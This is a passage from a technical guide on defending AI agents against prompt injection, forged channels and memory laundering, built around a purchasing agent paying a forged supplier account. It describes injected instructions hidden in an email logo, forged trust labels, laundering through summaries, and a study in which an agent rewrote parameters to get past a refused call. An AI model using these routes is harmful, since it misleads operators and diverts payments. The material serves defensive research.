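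Attack success also depends on the type of task. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the same kind of attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With extra safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%.

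Summaries of system cards can mislead. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, objects that the same card also shows the model and its safeguards becoming less effective at blocking injections. Both can be right, because a model may improve on one benchmark and get worse in another setting. Developers should look for the result closest to their planned use and give little weight to the headline.

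OpenAI's injection figures don't separate forged claims from other attacks, so we can't tell from them whether the model follows the tag or recognises the trick. The distinction matters most to developers when attackers come up with a new trick.

### Better obedience doesn't stop a forged channel

All these remedies make the model follow origin tags more reliably. That helps against a forged claim but not against a forged channel, where the tag itself is wrong. If an attacker has put account B into the registry and the operator has told the model to get account numbers there, a well-trained model will use account B. In the modified architecture, the registry would have a trusted label, so the attention term would be about zero and the forged row would get as much attention as a genuine one. Zhang and colleagues' test against attackers with full access to the model doesn't cover this case,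 because those attackers could change the text but not its label.

Training a model to trust the tag might even help a forger slightly, because the model may be less likely to question a strangely worded registry row than one that judges messages partly by their wording. The effect is minor, since a competent forger will copy the usual format anyway. But a developer can't count a model's score on the instruction hierarchy as protection for the registry, which still needs evidence from outside the message, such as a signature.

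### A short test

A developer can measure the influence of tag and wording separately by changing one at a time.

1. Set up a copy of the agent with the same model, program, system prompt and kind of stored notes as the real one. Replace its tools with dummies that record each call and do nothing.
2. Pick two channels, such as the owner's messages and email, and write some requests that the owner may make but an outsider may not. Paying a dummy account is a good example.
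3. Run each request in four versions. Give it the email tag or the owner tag, and either leave the text plain or add a claim that it comes from the owner. Keep everything else identical.
4. Count how often the agent attempts the action in each version.
5. Send harmless requests through both channels as well, and count how many the agent completes.

The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

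| Tag | Plain text | Text claims to be from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 2% | 31% |
| Owner | 96% | 97% |

The tag has an effect of 94 points (down the first column). A forged claim has an effect of 29 points (across the first row), which should be close to zero. This model usually follows the tag, but an outsider who lies about the source gets the owner's authority nearly a third of the time. For this action, the operator should therefore have the gate check the tag instead of leaving the decision to the model.

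Small samples can miss even large effects. Han calculates that 20 runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 43 points or more, and 100 runs only differences of about 19 or more. A forged claim that never works in 100 runs could still have a true success rate of around 3%. At 100 runs per version, one pair of channels takes 400 runs and all ten pairs take 4,000, so it makes sense to start with the pairs that outsiders can reach most easily. The test is worth repeating after any change to the model, prompt or program. It is also worth repeating occasionally when nothing has changed, because Han's unlabelled results on OpenClaw differed considerably between two runs. Because the test uses fixed wording, it can reveal a weakness but can't rule out that an attacker who adapts will find another.

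The operator wants the 96% in the bottom row, because the agent should do what its owner asks. An attacker who took over the owner's account could expect the same success rate.

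## Authenticate the channel, and know what a signature proves

The connector has to establish who sent each message before tagging it, so that an attacker's message doesn't get the owner's tag. The purchasing agent's chat connector identified senders by display name, which is very weak evidence. Cryptography can show that the sender held a particular secret key, but not how they got it or whether what they wrote is true.

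### Signatures, connections and tokens

The sender of a message uses a private key to compute a digital signature from it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If one character of the message changes, the check fails. HMAC, which takes less computation, uses the same secret key to create and check an authentication code, so anyone who can check a message can also forge one.

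In mutual TLS, each side of a connection proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links a name to a public key. This protects messages only while they travel over that connection. If a message carries its own signature, a receiver can still check it after the message has passed through relays, queues or logs, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026). *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) deals with a relay between an agent and its model that could rewrite the model's replies before the agent acts on them. It proposes having a gateway in front of the model sign those replies and a small program beside the agent check them.

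Many access tokens work for anyone who holds them, as the Drift thefts showed. An audience-bound token names the service that should accept it, so a thief who steals a token for the accounting system can't use it at the supplier registry. A sender-constrained token requires its user to prove possession of a private key, so copying the token is not enough.

### One signed message from the supplier

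Suppose the supplier's billing system signs its notices, and the company recorded the system's public key when it entered into its contract with the supplier. The supplier now reports that it has moved to account B.

1. The billing system writes the notice in a fixed format, with the sender, the recipient, the time and a nonce, a random number that it never uses again.
2. It signs all of this with its private key and sends it.
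3. The company's connector looks up the public key it has on file for the supplier. It ignores any key that comes with the message.
4. It checks the signature, the recipient and the time, and confirms that it hasn't seen the nonce before.
5. If everything passes, it attaches the tag "supplier-signed". Otherwise it attaches "web".
6. The policy table supplies a rating for the tag, and the action gate decides what the notice may do.

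*aiAuthZ* (2026) does much the same for messages from an agent's users. Its HMAC covers the user, the session, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the content, a nonce and the time. By default, *aiAuthZ* accepts messages only within a 300-second window. Every tool call must also carry the identifier of the session's current verified message. Writing "the owner approved this" in a message gives the sender no extra authority.

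The fixed format matters because two programs can read the same signed bytes differently. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of the internet address 0127.0.0.1, which one program reads as 127.0.0.1 and another as 87.0.0.1. If the connector and the payment tool read an account number differently, the company could pay the wrong account even though the signature was valid. Ghosh's protocol accepts a value as proof only if all the common parsers would interpret it the same way.

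### Signed segments inside a prompt

In the steps above, ordinary code uses the tag. *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) also shows it to the model. A program divides the prompt into segments and gives each one a type, such as instructions or content, and a rating of trusted, partially trusted or untrusted. It then signs each segment together with its labels. A gateway checks every signature before the prompt reaches the model and rejects the whole prompt if any signature fails. The model does no cryptography, but it has to respect the ratings in the labelled text it receives.

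Peh tested this with restaurant reviews, some of which contained an instruction to output a score of 100. Without the defence, the attack worked in 260 of 300 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the defence, none of 300 attempts worked.

This is a good result, but it is little evidence about signatures. The protected prompts contained the labels and a list of strict rules, including one never to follow instructions in untrusted segments. Peh didn't test the same labels and rules without signatures, and since the models never checked a signature, unsigned labels might have worked equally well. The signatures matter when an attacker writes a fake "trusted" segment. Peh tried that once, and the gateway rejected it. The main experiment used only one style of attack, and Peh presents it as a proof of concept.

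The signature protects a rating only after someone has chosen it. Peh suggests rating "authoritative database records" as trusted, which would include the supplier registry and any forged row in it. If the program signs registry rows as it builds the prompt, it will sign whatever the registry then contains. If it instead signs each row on entry, a database administrator who later changes the account number invalidates the signature. Neither arrangement stops someone who enters the false row through a clerk's login.

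The published checking procedure verifies a segment's signature but not its age, so an attacker who obtained an old trusted segment could insert it into a new prompt, and it would pass the check.

### Trust for a person on a device

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) uses a more precise source tag that records the channel, the principal (the person or account behind the message) and the device. The operator assigns trust to pairs of principal and device, whatever the channel. For example, the operator might trust the owner's account on the owner's phone but not on an unknown laptop. Messages from a thief who has only the password then get a low-trust tag, provided the connector can verify which device sent them, for example by a key stored on the device.

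A trusted sender isn't enough, however. In the paper's main example, an attacker's email recommends a daily "health check" and includes a web address. The agent saves a summary of the email. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker. The owner did give the order. In a small trial, the model created the attacker's job in 19 of 20 runs, even though it saw the stored note with a security warning around it.

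Their gate therefore checks everything that may have influenced an action, including all the text the model has seen in the session. It allows the action only if every source is trusted or the owner has issued a grant. Each grant covers one exact action and contains a hash of the action's type, inputs, arguments, target and device, along with an expiry time and a single-use number. The grant arrives from a companion device over a hardware-attested channel, meaning a chip in the device certifies it. The model cannot write to that channel.

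For the purchasing agent, the owner's phone would show the amount and account B, and the owner would approve or refuse. If hostile text then changed the account, the hash would no longer match. A second payment would need a second grant. The drawback is that after the agent reads one outside email, every later payment in that session needs the owner's approval.

Maloyan and Namiot offer a proof sketch that every action the gate allows has either only trusted sources or a fresh grant for exactly that action. The theorem has seven assumptions:

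- every read and write passes through a monitored point;
- the connector sets each tag from an authenticated source, and the model can't edit it;
- the system can list everything that influenced an action, and refuses the action if it can't;
- grants arrive only over the separate channel;
- nobody can forge a grant, and the system itself verifies who issued it;
- the record of used grants is permanent, and no two actions can use the same grant;
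- the hash function is secure, and the same action always produces the same bytes.

The second of these is the correct-label assumption. If the operator lists the registry's service account and server as a trusted pair, a payment based on a forged row can go through without any grant and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't require the owner to understand what they approve, and Maloyan and Namiot list confusing approval screens among the remaining risks. Their software covers five of the ten monitored points and passes its 42 tests, but they have not yet measured how well it stops attacks in a deployed agent.

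### Labels for hidden content

A connector can tag an email correctly without detecting everything in it. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the logo of an email signature. A text scanner finds nothing suspicious in the image, but a tool that later extracts its text or hidden data passes the instructions to the agent as ordinary tool output.

The defence labels a decoding tool's output "untrusted" as soon as the tool returns it. The software layer that runs the tools then uses HMAC to sign the label and the decoded text together, with a key the agents never see. Before any critical action, such as a payment, the layer checks where the request came from.

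Without a defence, all 24 test attacks succeeded. A keyword scanner let 15 through, and the new defence, which signs its labels, stopped all 24. A simpler tracker with unsigned labels also stopped all 24, so the signature added nothing as long as the labels stayed within one trusted system. It helped when a compromised relay passed a forged "trusted" label to another system, which could judge the label only by its signature.

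In another of their tests, a compromised agent followed a hidden instruction and tried to export secrets, presenting a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated tool's output. A checker that looked only at the label's signature allowed the export. The full defence blocked it because the layer had kept its own record that decoded content had entered the session. The purchasing agent's gate needs a similar check, so that a valid signature on the row for account A can't authorise a payment to account B.

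The defence depends on a complete list of decoding tools. When the researchers left one off the list, its output counted as trusted and the attack succeeded. The rule can also block legitimate tasks. One of the three tested was to pay an invoice whose number came from a scanned image, and the agent could complete it only after an authorised, logged step marked that number as trusted.

### Messages between agents

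Agents from different companies can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google introduced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now manages. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* specifies that the message carries no user or client identity. The sender's credentials travel in a header of the web request that delivers it. *The Envelope Layer* notes that no cryptographic mechanism ties a claim of origin in the message to that header.

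This works reasonably well when two agents talk directly. But suppose the supplier's agent sends its change-of-account notice through an invoicing agent, which logs in to the purchasing agent with its own credentials. The purchasing agent can verify who delivered the notice, but it has to trust the invoicing agent's claim that the supplier wrote it.

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 1.0.0 of the A2A standard and found eleven weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without breaking any of the standard's rules. One is this loss of identity between agents. If an agent at the end of a chain asks the user for credentials, the request appears to come from the agent nearest the user, and a malicious agent in the middle can keep the credentials. A2A also lets agents sign the "card" that advertises their skills, but the signature shows who published the card, not whether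 the agent has those skills.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the original requester and every agent in the chain, along with audience-bound, sender-constrained credentials. Even without such a token, the supplier can sign the notice directly, and the purchasing agent's connector can then check it in the usual way, whoever delivers it.

Ghosh's protocol also requires evidence for what a message claims. If an agent writes that Alice approved a refund, it has to attach a record of her approval from a log the agent can't edit. In a test with 712 false messages, plain A2A accepted all of them, and a combination of three signing standards accepted 51.3%. Ghosh's protocol accepted ten, all of which cited something that was no longer true. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and A2A's score is unsurprising because it isn't designed to check such claims. The 51.3%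 is more informative, because it shows that a system can sign a great deal and still accept false statements.

### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The company's own records link that key to the supplier's name, and the date is whatever the signer wrote. A correctly verified message can therefore still do harm in at least five ways.

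| Case | How it could affect the purchasing agent | Checks that narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | A thief copies the supplier's key and signs a notice for account B | Hardware that won't release the key; short-lived keys; revocation |
| Compromised signer | An intruder makes the supplier's billing system sign the notice | A separate device on which a person approves what it signs |
| Honest signer, hostile data | The supplier's agent copies account B from a fake letter and signs it | Checks before signing; confirmation from an independent source |
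| Enrolment mistake | The company records an attacker's public key as the supplier's | Confirmation of the key by phone, using the number in the contract |
| Replayed message | Someone resends the owner's signed approval of last month's payment | A nonce, a time limit and a named recipient |

**Stolen keys.** Peh recommends replacing service keys every 30 to 90 days and using separate keys for different levels of trust. If a thief steals a 90-day key on a random day, it will still work for 45 days on average, which is long enough to make a fraudulent payment. Revoking the key is faster, but someone has to notice the theft first. After a theft, the company can't rely on the dates in signed messages to identify those sent before it, because the thief can sign any date. It needs its own record of when each message arrived. Ghosh advises receivers to treat everything they have accepted since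 the leak as unverified. Ghosh's draft protocol uses one key for messages, grants and the log's checkpoints, so a thief who stole it could forge all three.

**Compromised signers.** Special hardware can stop a thief from copying a key, but an intruder on the same machine may still be able to request signatures. A separate device helps only if it shows the actual account number and the person reads it.

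**Valid signatures on tampered data.** Chen and colleagues tested signing in a group of agents that passed a user's requirements to one another. One agent extracted the requirements, ordinary code signed the list, and more code checked the final decision against it. When an attacker changed the list in transit, the signed version never led to a violation, while the unsigned version led to one in 79.2% of runs with the main model, Qwen3-8B. The attacker then added a single line before the signing step. The table shows how often the system went ahead with a decision that broke a requirement.

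| Model | No attack | One hostile line before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every violation under this attack involved a list that the attacker had corrupted before the code signed it. A set of checks before signing would have blocked all of these violations, but it would also have refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. These results are a best case because the checks' word lists were based on the attack templates.

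Payment systems have the same limitation. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, turns a purchase into a series of signed mandates for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that these signatures do not guarantee that the information behind the mandates was trustworthy.

**Enrolment mistakes.** An attacker who can persuade the company to accept a new signing key doesn't need to steal the old one. If the company accepts key changes by email, an attacker can forge that email first and then commit the same bank-account fraud with a signed request. A change of key should need at least as much proof as a change of bank account. Lotfi and colleagues warn against a similar shortcut in A2A, where a card can link to the key that verifies its signature. They want agents checking a signed claim about skills to ignore that link and get the key from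 a source they have already chosen to trust.

**Replayed messages.** A nonce, or single-use value, prevents replay only if the receiver remembers which nonces it has seen. If two copies of a payment service keep separate lists, an attacker can use the same approval once on each. Ghosh therefore has all copies share one list, and if a restart erases it, the receiver refuses any message dated before the restart. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) uses nonces to address replay in AP2. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), these nonces add about 3.8 milliseconds but do not stop attacks through a message's content.

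### Fewer forgeries, but more convincing ones

Despite these gaps, authentication is well worth having. It stops attackers who can only copy a display name, imitate a service or alter a message in transit. It also makes the correct-label assumption testable. A tester can send the connector messages that have the wrong key, contain a changed digit, have expired, are addressed to another company or have already been delivered. Each test has a known correct outcome, unlike a test of whether a clerk is honest.

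A thief who does get a key, however, benefits from the extra trust the agent places in signed messages. In the earlier example, f, the chance that the channel was forged, was about 0.09 for a changed account, and the agent had to ask the owner when the invoice was above about $240. If signatures stop nine out of ten forgeries, f falls to about 0.01, and the same calculation raises the limit to about $2,040.

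The lower f is justified on average, at least until attackers respond by stealing more keys. But a thief with the supplier's key may now be able to redirect a $1,500 invoice to account B without the agent asking the owner, which it previously would have done. Not asking adds this risk and saves very little effort, because genuine changes are rare. The operator can use signatures to reject forgeries and still have the agent ask about every change that passes.

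## Track origin and require independent confirmation

A connector tags a message when it arrives, but the agent then summarizes the message, passes parts of it to tools and saves notes. If account B came in an outside email and turns up in the agent's notes a month later, the "supplier-email" tag may be gone. Researchers call it laundering when untrusted content loses its untrusted tag by passing through a trusted tool or the agent's own summary. Origin tracking prevents this by giving every copy the tag of its source. But tracking can't correct a tag that was false from the start, so the agent also needs confirmation from a source the forger doesn't control.

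### Three routes for laundering

Louck describes three routes, which could carry account B past the purchasing agent's gate as follows:

- The agent's own summary. The agent reads the email and saves a note that the supplier has moved to account B. The note is in the agent's words and no longer mentions the email.
- A trusted tool's echo. An internal reporting tool reads the company mailbox and lists account B in a report, which reaches the agent as an internal tool's reply.
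- Manufactured agreement. The attacker puts account B in an email, on a web page and in a shared document, and the agent takes the three mentions for confirmation.

An attacker may need only one message to make several sources appear to agree. *We hardened an LLM agent* (Buchilin, 2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent that filed incoming mail saved an attacker's forwarding rule to the company's knowledge base. The agent that sent mail and a separate model that checked outgoing messages then both found the rule there, so both were relying on the same email.

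Laundering also happens without any special effort by an attacker. For *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a fact or gave an instruction. In the other, the same content came from a tool, a document or the assistant, and the user never accepted it. Seven models then wrote notes on these conversations under seven sets of memory instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave the unapproved content more authority than its source had. In the remaining combination, the notes included none of that content. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unapproved items, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and gave 17.8% too much authority, which means they dropped the limits on about two-thirds of the items they kept.

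Zhan and colleagues also tested what agents later did with these notes. Given a note without its source, agents took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time and the permitted action 49.4% of the time, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the note's text only reduced forbidden actions to 40.5%, while attaching a separate authority label reduced them to 5.8%. In a complete system that assigned the labels automatically, forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before. The researchers assumed that an attacker can't alter the record of who said what in the original conversation.

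An agent can invent permissions even when nobody is attacking it. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had models keep notes on permissions that changed over time. With one update method, the models recorded false authority for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. When the notes contained false authority, the agents carrying out the tasks acted on it in 99.0% of trials.

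The same thing can happen within one session. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's input, the program replaces the older part with a summary, and an outsider's request may then look like the user's. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that an origin tag doesn't show whether someone has replayed, reordered or left out a genuine user message. Its gate therefore requires all of the user's messages in their original order.

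### Tracking preserves the first tag, even a false one

In Singh's flood test of the Nous memory, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when false messages that passed through a trusted tool took on the tool's rating, and 0% when they kept the rating of their original source. The results were the same for a small coding assistant after an attacker planted a false statement about which database a project used.

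In these tests, Singh applied the lower rating directly. Software that follows a piece of text through every tool is much harder to build, and Singh leaves it to future work.

Suppose the attacker writes account B directly into the supplier registry. Its first tag is "registry", and tracking copies that tag to every later copy of the account. If a trusted reporting tool reads the row, its report also counts as trusted, because all its inputs had trusted tags. Even perfect tracking doesn't help, because the account never had a lower rating to restore.

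*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also relies on labels being correct. Its memory gate let no unauthorised high-risk action through, but only "with intact platform-maintained provenance".

### How TMA-NM works

TMA-NM, the system Louck published in June 2026, combines tracking with a rule about confirmation. It has four steps:

1. Tag at writing. A monitor outside the model records the origin of each item as it enters memory and sets what the item may do.
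2. Inherit distrust. Anything derived from outside content counts as outside content, including the agent's summaries. The monitor can't see inside a tool, so it checks what the agent passed in. If any input is untrusted, the whole output is untrusted.
3. Check the action. Before a payment or another consequential action, the gate takes the value that matters, such as the account number, and looks for untrusted items in memory that support it. If it finds none, it allows the action.
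4. Require two sources. If it does find one, it allows the action only if at least two independent trusted sources name the same value, or if the user has approved exactly this action. The approval covers the tool, the value and the amount, and works once.

Repeated untrusted items add nothing to the count in step 4, which blocks manufactured agreement. Inheritance blocks the other two routes.

Louck states three theorems about designs of this kind. In words, they are:

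- Insufficiency. If a gate decides from an item's wording, or from a recorded link that laundering can break, an untrusted item can cause a consequential action.
- Necessity. If the system doesn't fix the origin when it writes the item, the same failure is possible.
- Sufficiency. If the system fixes the origin at writing and raises an item's authority only through independent trusted sources or the user's approval, the failure can't occur.

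A model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach, confirmed the third result for a system with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a two-source rule. It checked 3,270 states. Louck extends the result to larger systems with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly done by hand. All three theorems concern items with an untrusted origin, so they don't cover a forged registry row.

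The table gives attack success rates over eight language models. The laundering column averages the three routes.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking within one session only | 84% | 68% |
| Lineage (recorded links between notes and sources) | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Content scoring stopped the direct attack but was no better against laundering than having no defence. Lineage resisted manufactured agreement but failed on summaries and echoes. In a smaller test, a stricter version that refused whenever the origin was unclear stopped the summaries but let 74% of echoes through. It also blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin.

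Louck built the competing defences for the test, so the figures may not match the performance of the original products. The 0% is also not very surprising, because the gate is a fixed rule. If the tags are right, a model can influence only whether it attempts the action, so the experiment mostly confirms that the code implements the rule.

Another of Louck's tests, which is more informative about step 4, removed the confirmation rule. Attacks still never succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. In TMA-NM, then, confirmation lets honest outside information through, but it was not what stopped the attacks.

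### MemLineage and AGATE

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system that signs every memory entry and links it to the entries it came from. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the source influenced the new entry. An entry takes the lowest trust level among the sources whose weight exceeds a threshold. If no source exceeds the threshold, the entry counts as trusted.

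That default is the weak point. MemLineage stopped all three attacks in a scripted test, but Ouyang and Hou report that it can fail if the agent doesn't record the source or an attacker dilutes the source's influence. With a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage drops a source with weight 0.20. A long chain of summaries can also push a source below the threshold. A weight that starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 30% at each step is about 0.22 by the fifth. A higher threshold therefore gives less protection. A strict mode refuses sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded source, but it also blocked one of four harmless workflows.

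MemLineage can also repair an action instead of refusing it. If the account number comes from an attacker's text and a trusted bill gives a different one, the gate substitutes the bill's number. In a test with six pairs of banking tasks and attacks, this stopped every attack and completed four of the tasks, compared with two when the gate refused the action. But repair makes a forged trusted source more dangerous, because the gate itself would then insert the forged account number.

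*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks separately who authorised an action and where its data came from. A statement in a document that the user approved something can't create a permission. To trace data, AGATE compares short stretches of text in an outgoing action with text the agent has read, but in tests this let a risky call through and blocked harmless ones. In a mailbox clean-up test, the gate refused a call because of where its data came from, but the agent rewrote the parameters and a later call reached a dummy permanent-deletion tool. Six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios triggered a total of eight refusals, five of them because the agent was legitimately reusing text from a file. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of those tasks failed as a result.

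An account number is easier to track than prose because a payment tool takes it as a separate field. AGATE's problems are therefore a reason to track exact values wherever possible.

### The gap in the two-source rule

Louck offers the two-source rule as the answer to a compromised channel, because it "bounds the damage of any single compromised channel". This is easy to test on a forged registry row:

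1. The agent proposes to pay account B, which it found in the registry. The row has a trusted tag.
2. The gate looks for untrusted items that support account B. There are none, because the attacker wrote only to the registry.
3. The set of untrusted items is empty, so the published algorithm returns "allow". It never reaches the step that counts sources.

One forged channel is therefore enough, and the two-source rule never applies. According to Louck, to succeed an attacker has to forge an origin label, compromise at least two independent trusted sources, or compromise the channel for the user's approval. The first option takes only one forgery. Louck also notes in the limitations section that the agent acts on values from a trusted tool without prompting the user.

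Yet Louck reports a 0% attack success rate when an attacker controls a single trusted source. The two results are consistent because, in this test, the compromised source only confirms a value. The algorithm counts confirmations only after it finds an untrusted item behind the value, and it requires two, so the gate blocks the attack. If the compromised source had supplied the value itself, with no untrusted item behind it, the gate would not have counted confirmations at all. The 0% figure is therefore correct for a compromised source that confirms a value, but it does not cover one that supplies the value.

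The rule also treats honest changes more strictly than forged ones. When the supplier actually moves to account B, it sends an email, and a clerk updates the registry. Because the email is an untrusted item that supports B and the registry is only one trusted source, the gate refers the payment to the owner. A thief with the registry's token can change the account there without sending an email, so the gate pays immediately.

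### Confirm every consequential value

The repair is to remove the early exit. The gate then runs the same check wherever the value came from:

1. Take the value that the action depends on.
2. Count the independent trusted sources that name it, including the one that supplied it.
3. If there are at least k of them, and no trusted source names a different value, allow the action.
4. Otherwise, allow it only if the user has approved exactly this action.

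Louck did not test this version. The objection in step 3 is also an addition. The published algorithm counts only the sources in favour, so with three sources it would accept account B on two votes even if the third named account A.

Suppose the company's bank can report whether an account belongs to a named supplier, and the operator sets k to 2. The supplier's email counts as untrusted.

| Situation | Registry | Bank's check | Louck's rule | Repaired rule |
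|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | A | confirms A | pays A | pays A |
| Forged registry row | B | rejects B | pays B | asks the owner |
| Real change, announced by email | B | confirms B | pays B | pays B |
| Real change, bank's check is down | B | no answer | asks the owner | asks the owner |
| Registry and bank's check both forged | B | confirms B | pays B | pays B |

The two rules differ only in the second row, which is the forged channel.

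The owner's approval is now a possible weak point. If the registry has a 1% chance of being forged, and the owner wrongly approves one forged account in twenty, about 0.05% of payments go to forged accounts. That is five times the chance that two such independent sources are both forged. A better approval screen may therefore prevent more losses than a third source.

### What a second source is worth

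The chance that both sources are forged is

chance that the first is forged × chance that the second is forged when the first is.

If a registry and a second source are each forged with probability 0.01, and the forgeries are independent, the chance that both are forged is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If whatever forges the registry always forges the second source, the chance is 0.01 and the second source adds nothing. Most real pairs lie somewhere between. Suppose one in ten registry forgeries comes from an attacker who uses a stolen administrator login to forge both sources. The chance that both are forged is then at least 0.001. On a $100,000 invoice, the expected loss is $10 with full independence, about $100 with this partial overlap and $1,000 with complete overlap.

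Even for sources with nothing in common, 0.0001 is optimistic, because attackers choose their targets. Someone who has broken into the registry and knows about the bank's check has a strong reason to attack the check too.

Louck tested source independence with three models, in a setup where the attacker controlled some of the sources that confirmed a value. One version of the gate counted each source separately. The other counted sources from the same domain, such as two services from one vendor, as one source.

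| Sources the attacker controls | Sources required (k) | Simple count | Count by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Two in one domain | 2 | 67% | 0% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The 67% probably reflects how often the models attempted the payment, since many of the undefended models had the same rate. Once the attacker had enough votes, the gate did not block the payment. Setting k to 3 helped because the attacker controlled only two sources.

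Louck recommends k = 2 for routine, reversible actions. Large payments and other irreversible actions should require more sources, and the most dangerous should also require the user's approval.

Raising k also blocks more legitimate payments, so the number of available sources matters as much as k. The table assumes independent sources, each with a 1% chance of being forged and a 95% chance of supplying the correct value when asked. The gate counts only votes in favour.

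| Rule | Forged value passes | Genuine value passes without a question |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 1% | 95% |
| Two out of two | 0.01% | 90% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 99% |
| Three out of three | 0.0001% | 86% |

Requiring confirmation from two out of three sources is often the best choice. It lets through three times as many forgeries as requiring confirmation from two out of two, but it reduces the share of payments referred to the owner from about 10% to under 1%. If the gate also refers a payment to the owner whenever the third source contradicts the other two, it stops most of the extra forgeries.

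### What makes two sources independent

Louck treats sources as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators, and no upstream data in common. The operator can check this using the channel inventory. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this.

| Possible second source | What it shares with the registry | Independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting system | It feeds the registry's nightly import | No |
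| Contract on the company's file server | The same administrators can edit both | No |
| Supplier's signed notice | A clerk copied the registry row from it | Partly |
| Bank's account check | Nothing known | Yes |
| Call to the number in the paper contract | Nothing known | Yes |

Whether the signed notice provides independent confirmation depends on the attack. If someone changed the registry row without any notice from the supplier, checking for the notice would expose the change. But if a thief signed the notice with the supplier's stolen key and an honest clerk typed it in, the notice and the registry would both list account B, so comparing them would not reveal the fraud.

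The last criterion is impossible to meet completely, because every record of a supplier's bank account originally comes from the supplier. If an employee of the supplier gives everyone the same false account details, no second source will reveal the fraud. The operator can only make sure that an attacker who changes the data at one point can't change every record the gate checks.

Agreement between messages doesn't show whether they are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this with two reports that are each right 70% of the time. If they agree, the right confidence is 70% when one is a copy of the other and about 84.5% when they are independent. The reports look the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one case.

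Bara also tested this with a small language model that read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. A method that treated all the reports as independent produced ranges that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one report per company, they did so 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, the share fell to 26.3%. In Bara's statistical model, m reports with correlation ρ are worth

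m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. At the correlation of 0.33 measured before the main test, 32 reports are worth fewer than three.

Recording where data came from works much better than removing reports with similar wording. One wording-based method in Bara's study was very sensitive to changes in wording but barely sensitive to a fourfold change in the number of true sources. Origin records still can't rule out a shared cause that nobody wrote down, such as two services using the same login provider, and sources can misstate where their data came from. The domain labels in Louck's gate have the same limits, because somebody has to know that two services share a domain before the gate can count them as one.

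### The cost of confirmation, and what to do without a second source

Louck's rule requires confirmation only for values with untrusted support. The repaired rule covers every payment, but the gate doesn't have to repeat the check for each invoice. Once two sources have confirmed account A for a supplier, the gate can store the pair and pay later invoices to the same account. If the company has 300 suppliers and the owner has to confirm each one by hand at $20, the first round costs $6,000. After that, only new suppliers and changed accounts need confirmation. The stored pairs must be somewhere that neither the registry's users nor the agent can write to, or a forger could add account B there too.

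Louck notes that nobody has measured how often two independent sources exist for routine actions. The perfect score for legitimate actions in the main test came from cases where confirmation was available. Some facts will have only one source. A new supplier may have no payment history, and many internal records have no counterpart outside the company. Lowering k to 1 in those cases would bring back the original problem of relying on a single source, when the agent has little to check it against.

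The remaining option is to ask a person, who has to check a source the agent didn't read. For a new account, the owner could call the supplier on the number in the paper contract and have someone there read out the account number. If the owner instead looks up the supplier in the registry, sees account B and presses "approve", the confirmation comes from the same forged row.

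## Limit trusted actions, test with a forged source and repair the damage

Once the owner has approved account B by mistake, every check described so far lets the payment through. A limit that applies regardless of source, such as a cap on how much the agent may pay in a day, can still reduce the loss.

Bhattarai and Vu describe a general form of action gate. The operator writes a finite list of actions, and the model proposes one of them in a fixed format. Ordinary code applies rules to allow or deny the proposal, and a separate program makes the tool call. If that code is correct, no text can make the agent take an action that is missing from the list or that the rules deny. Permitted actions can still do harm. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, a user who is allowed to send email sends something harmful. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to pay suppliers can pay the wrong account.

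### Three gates and a forged registry row

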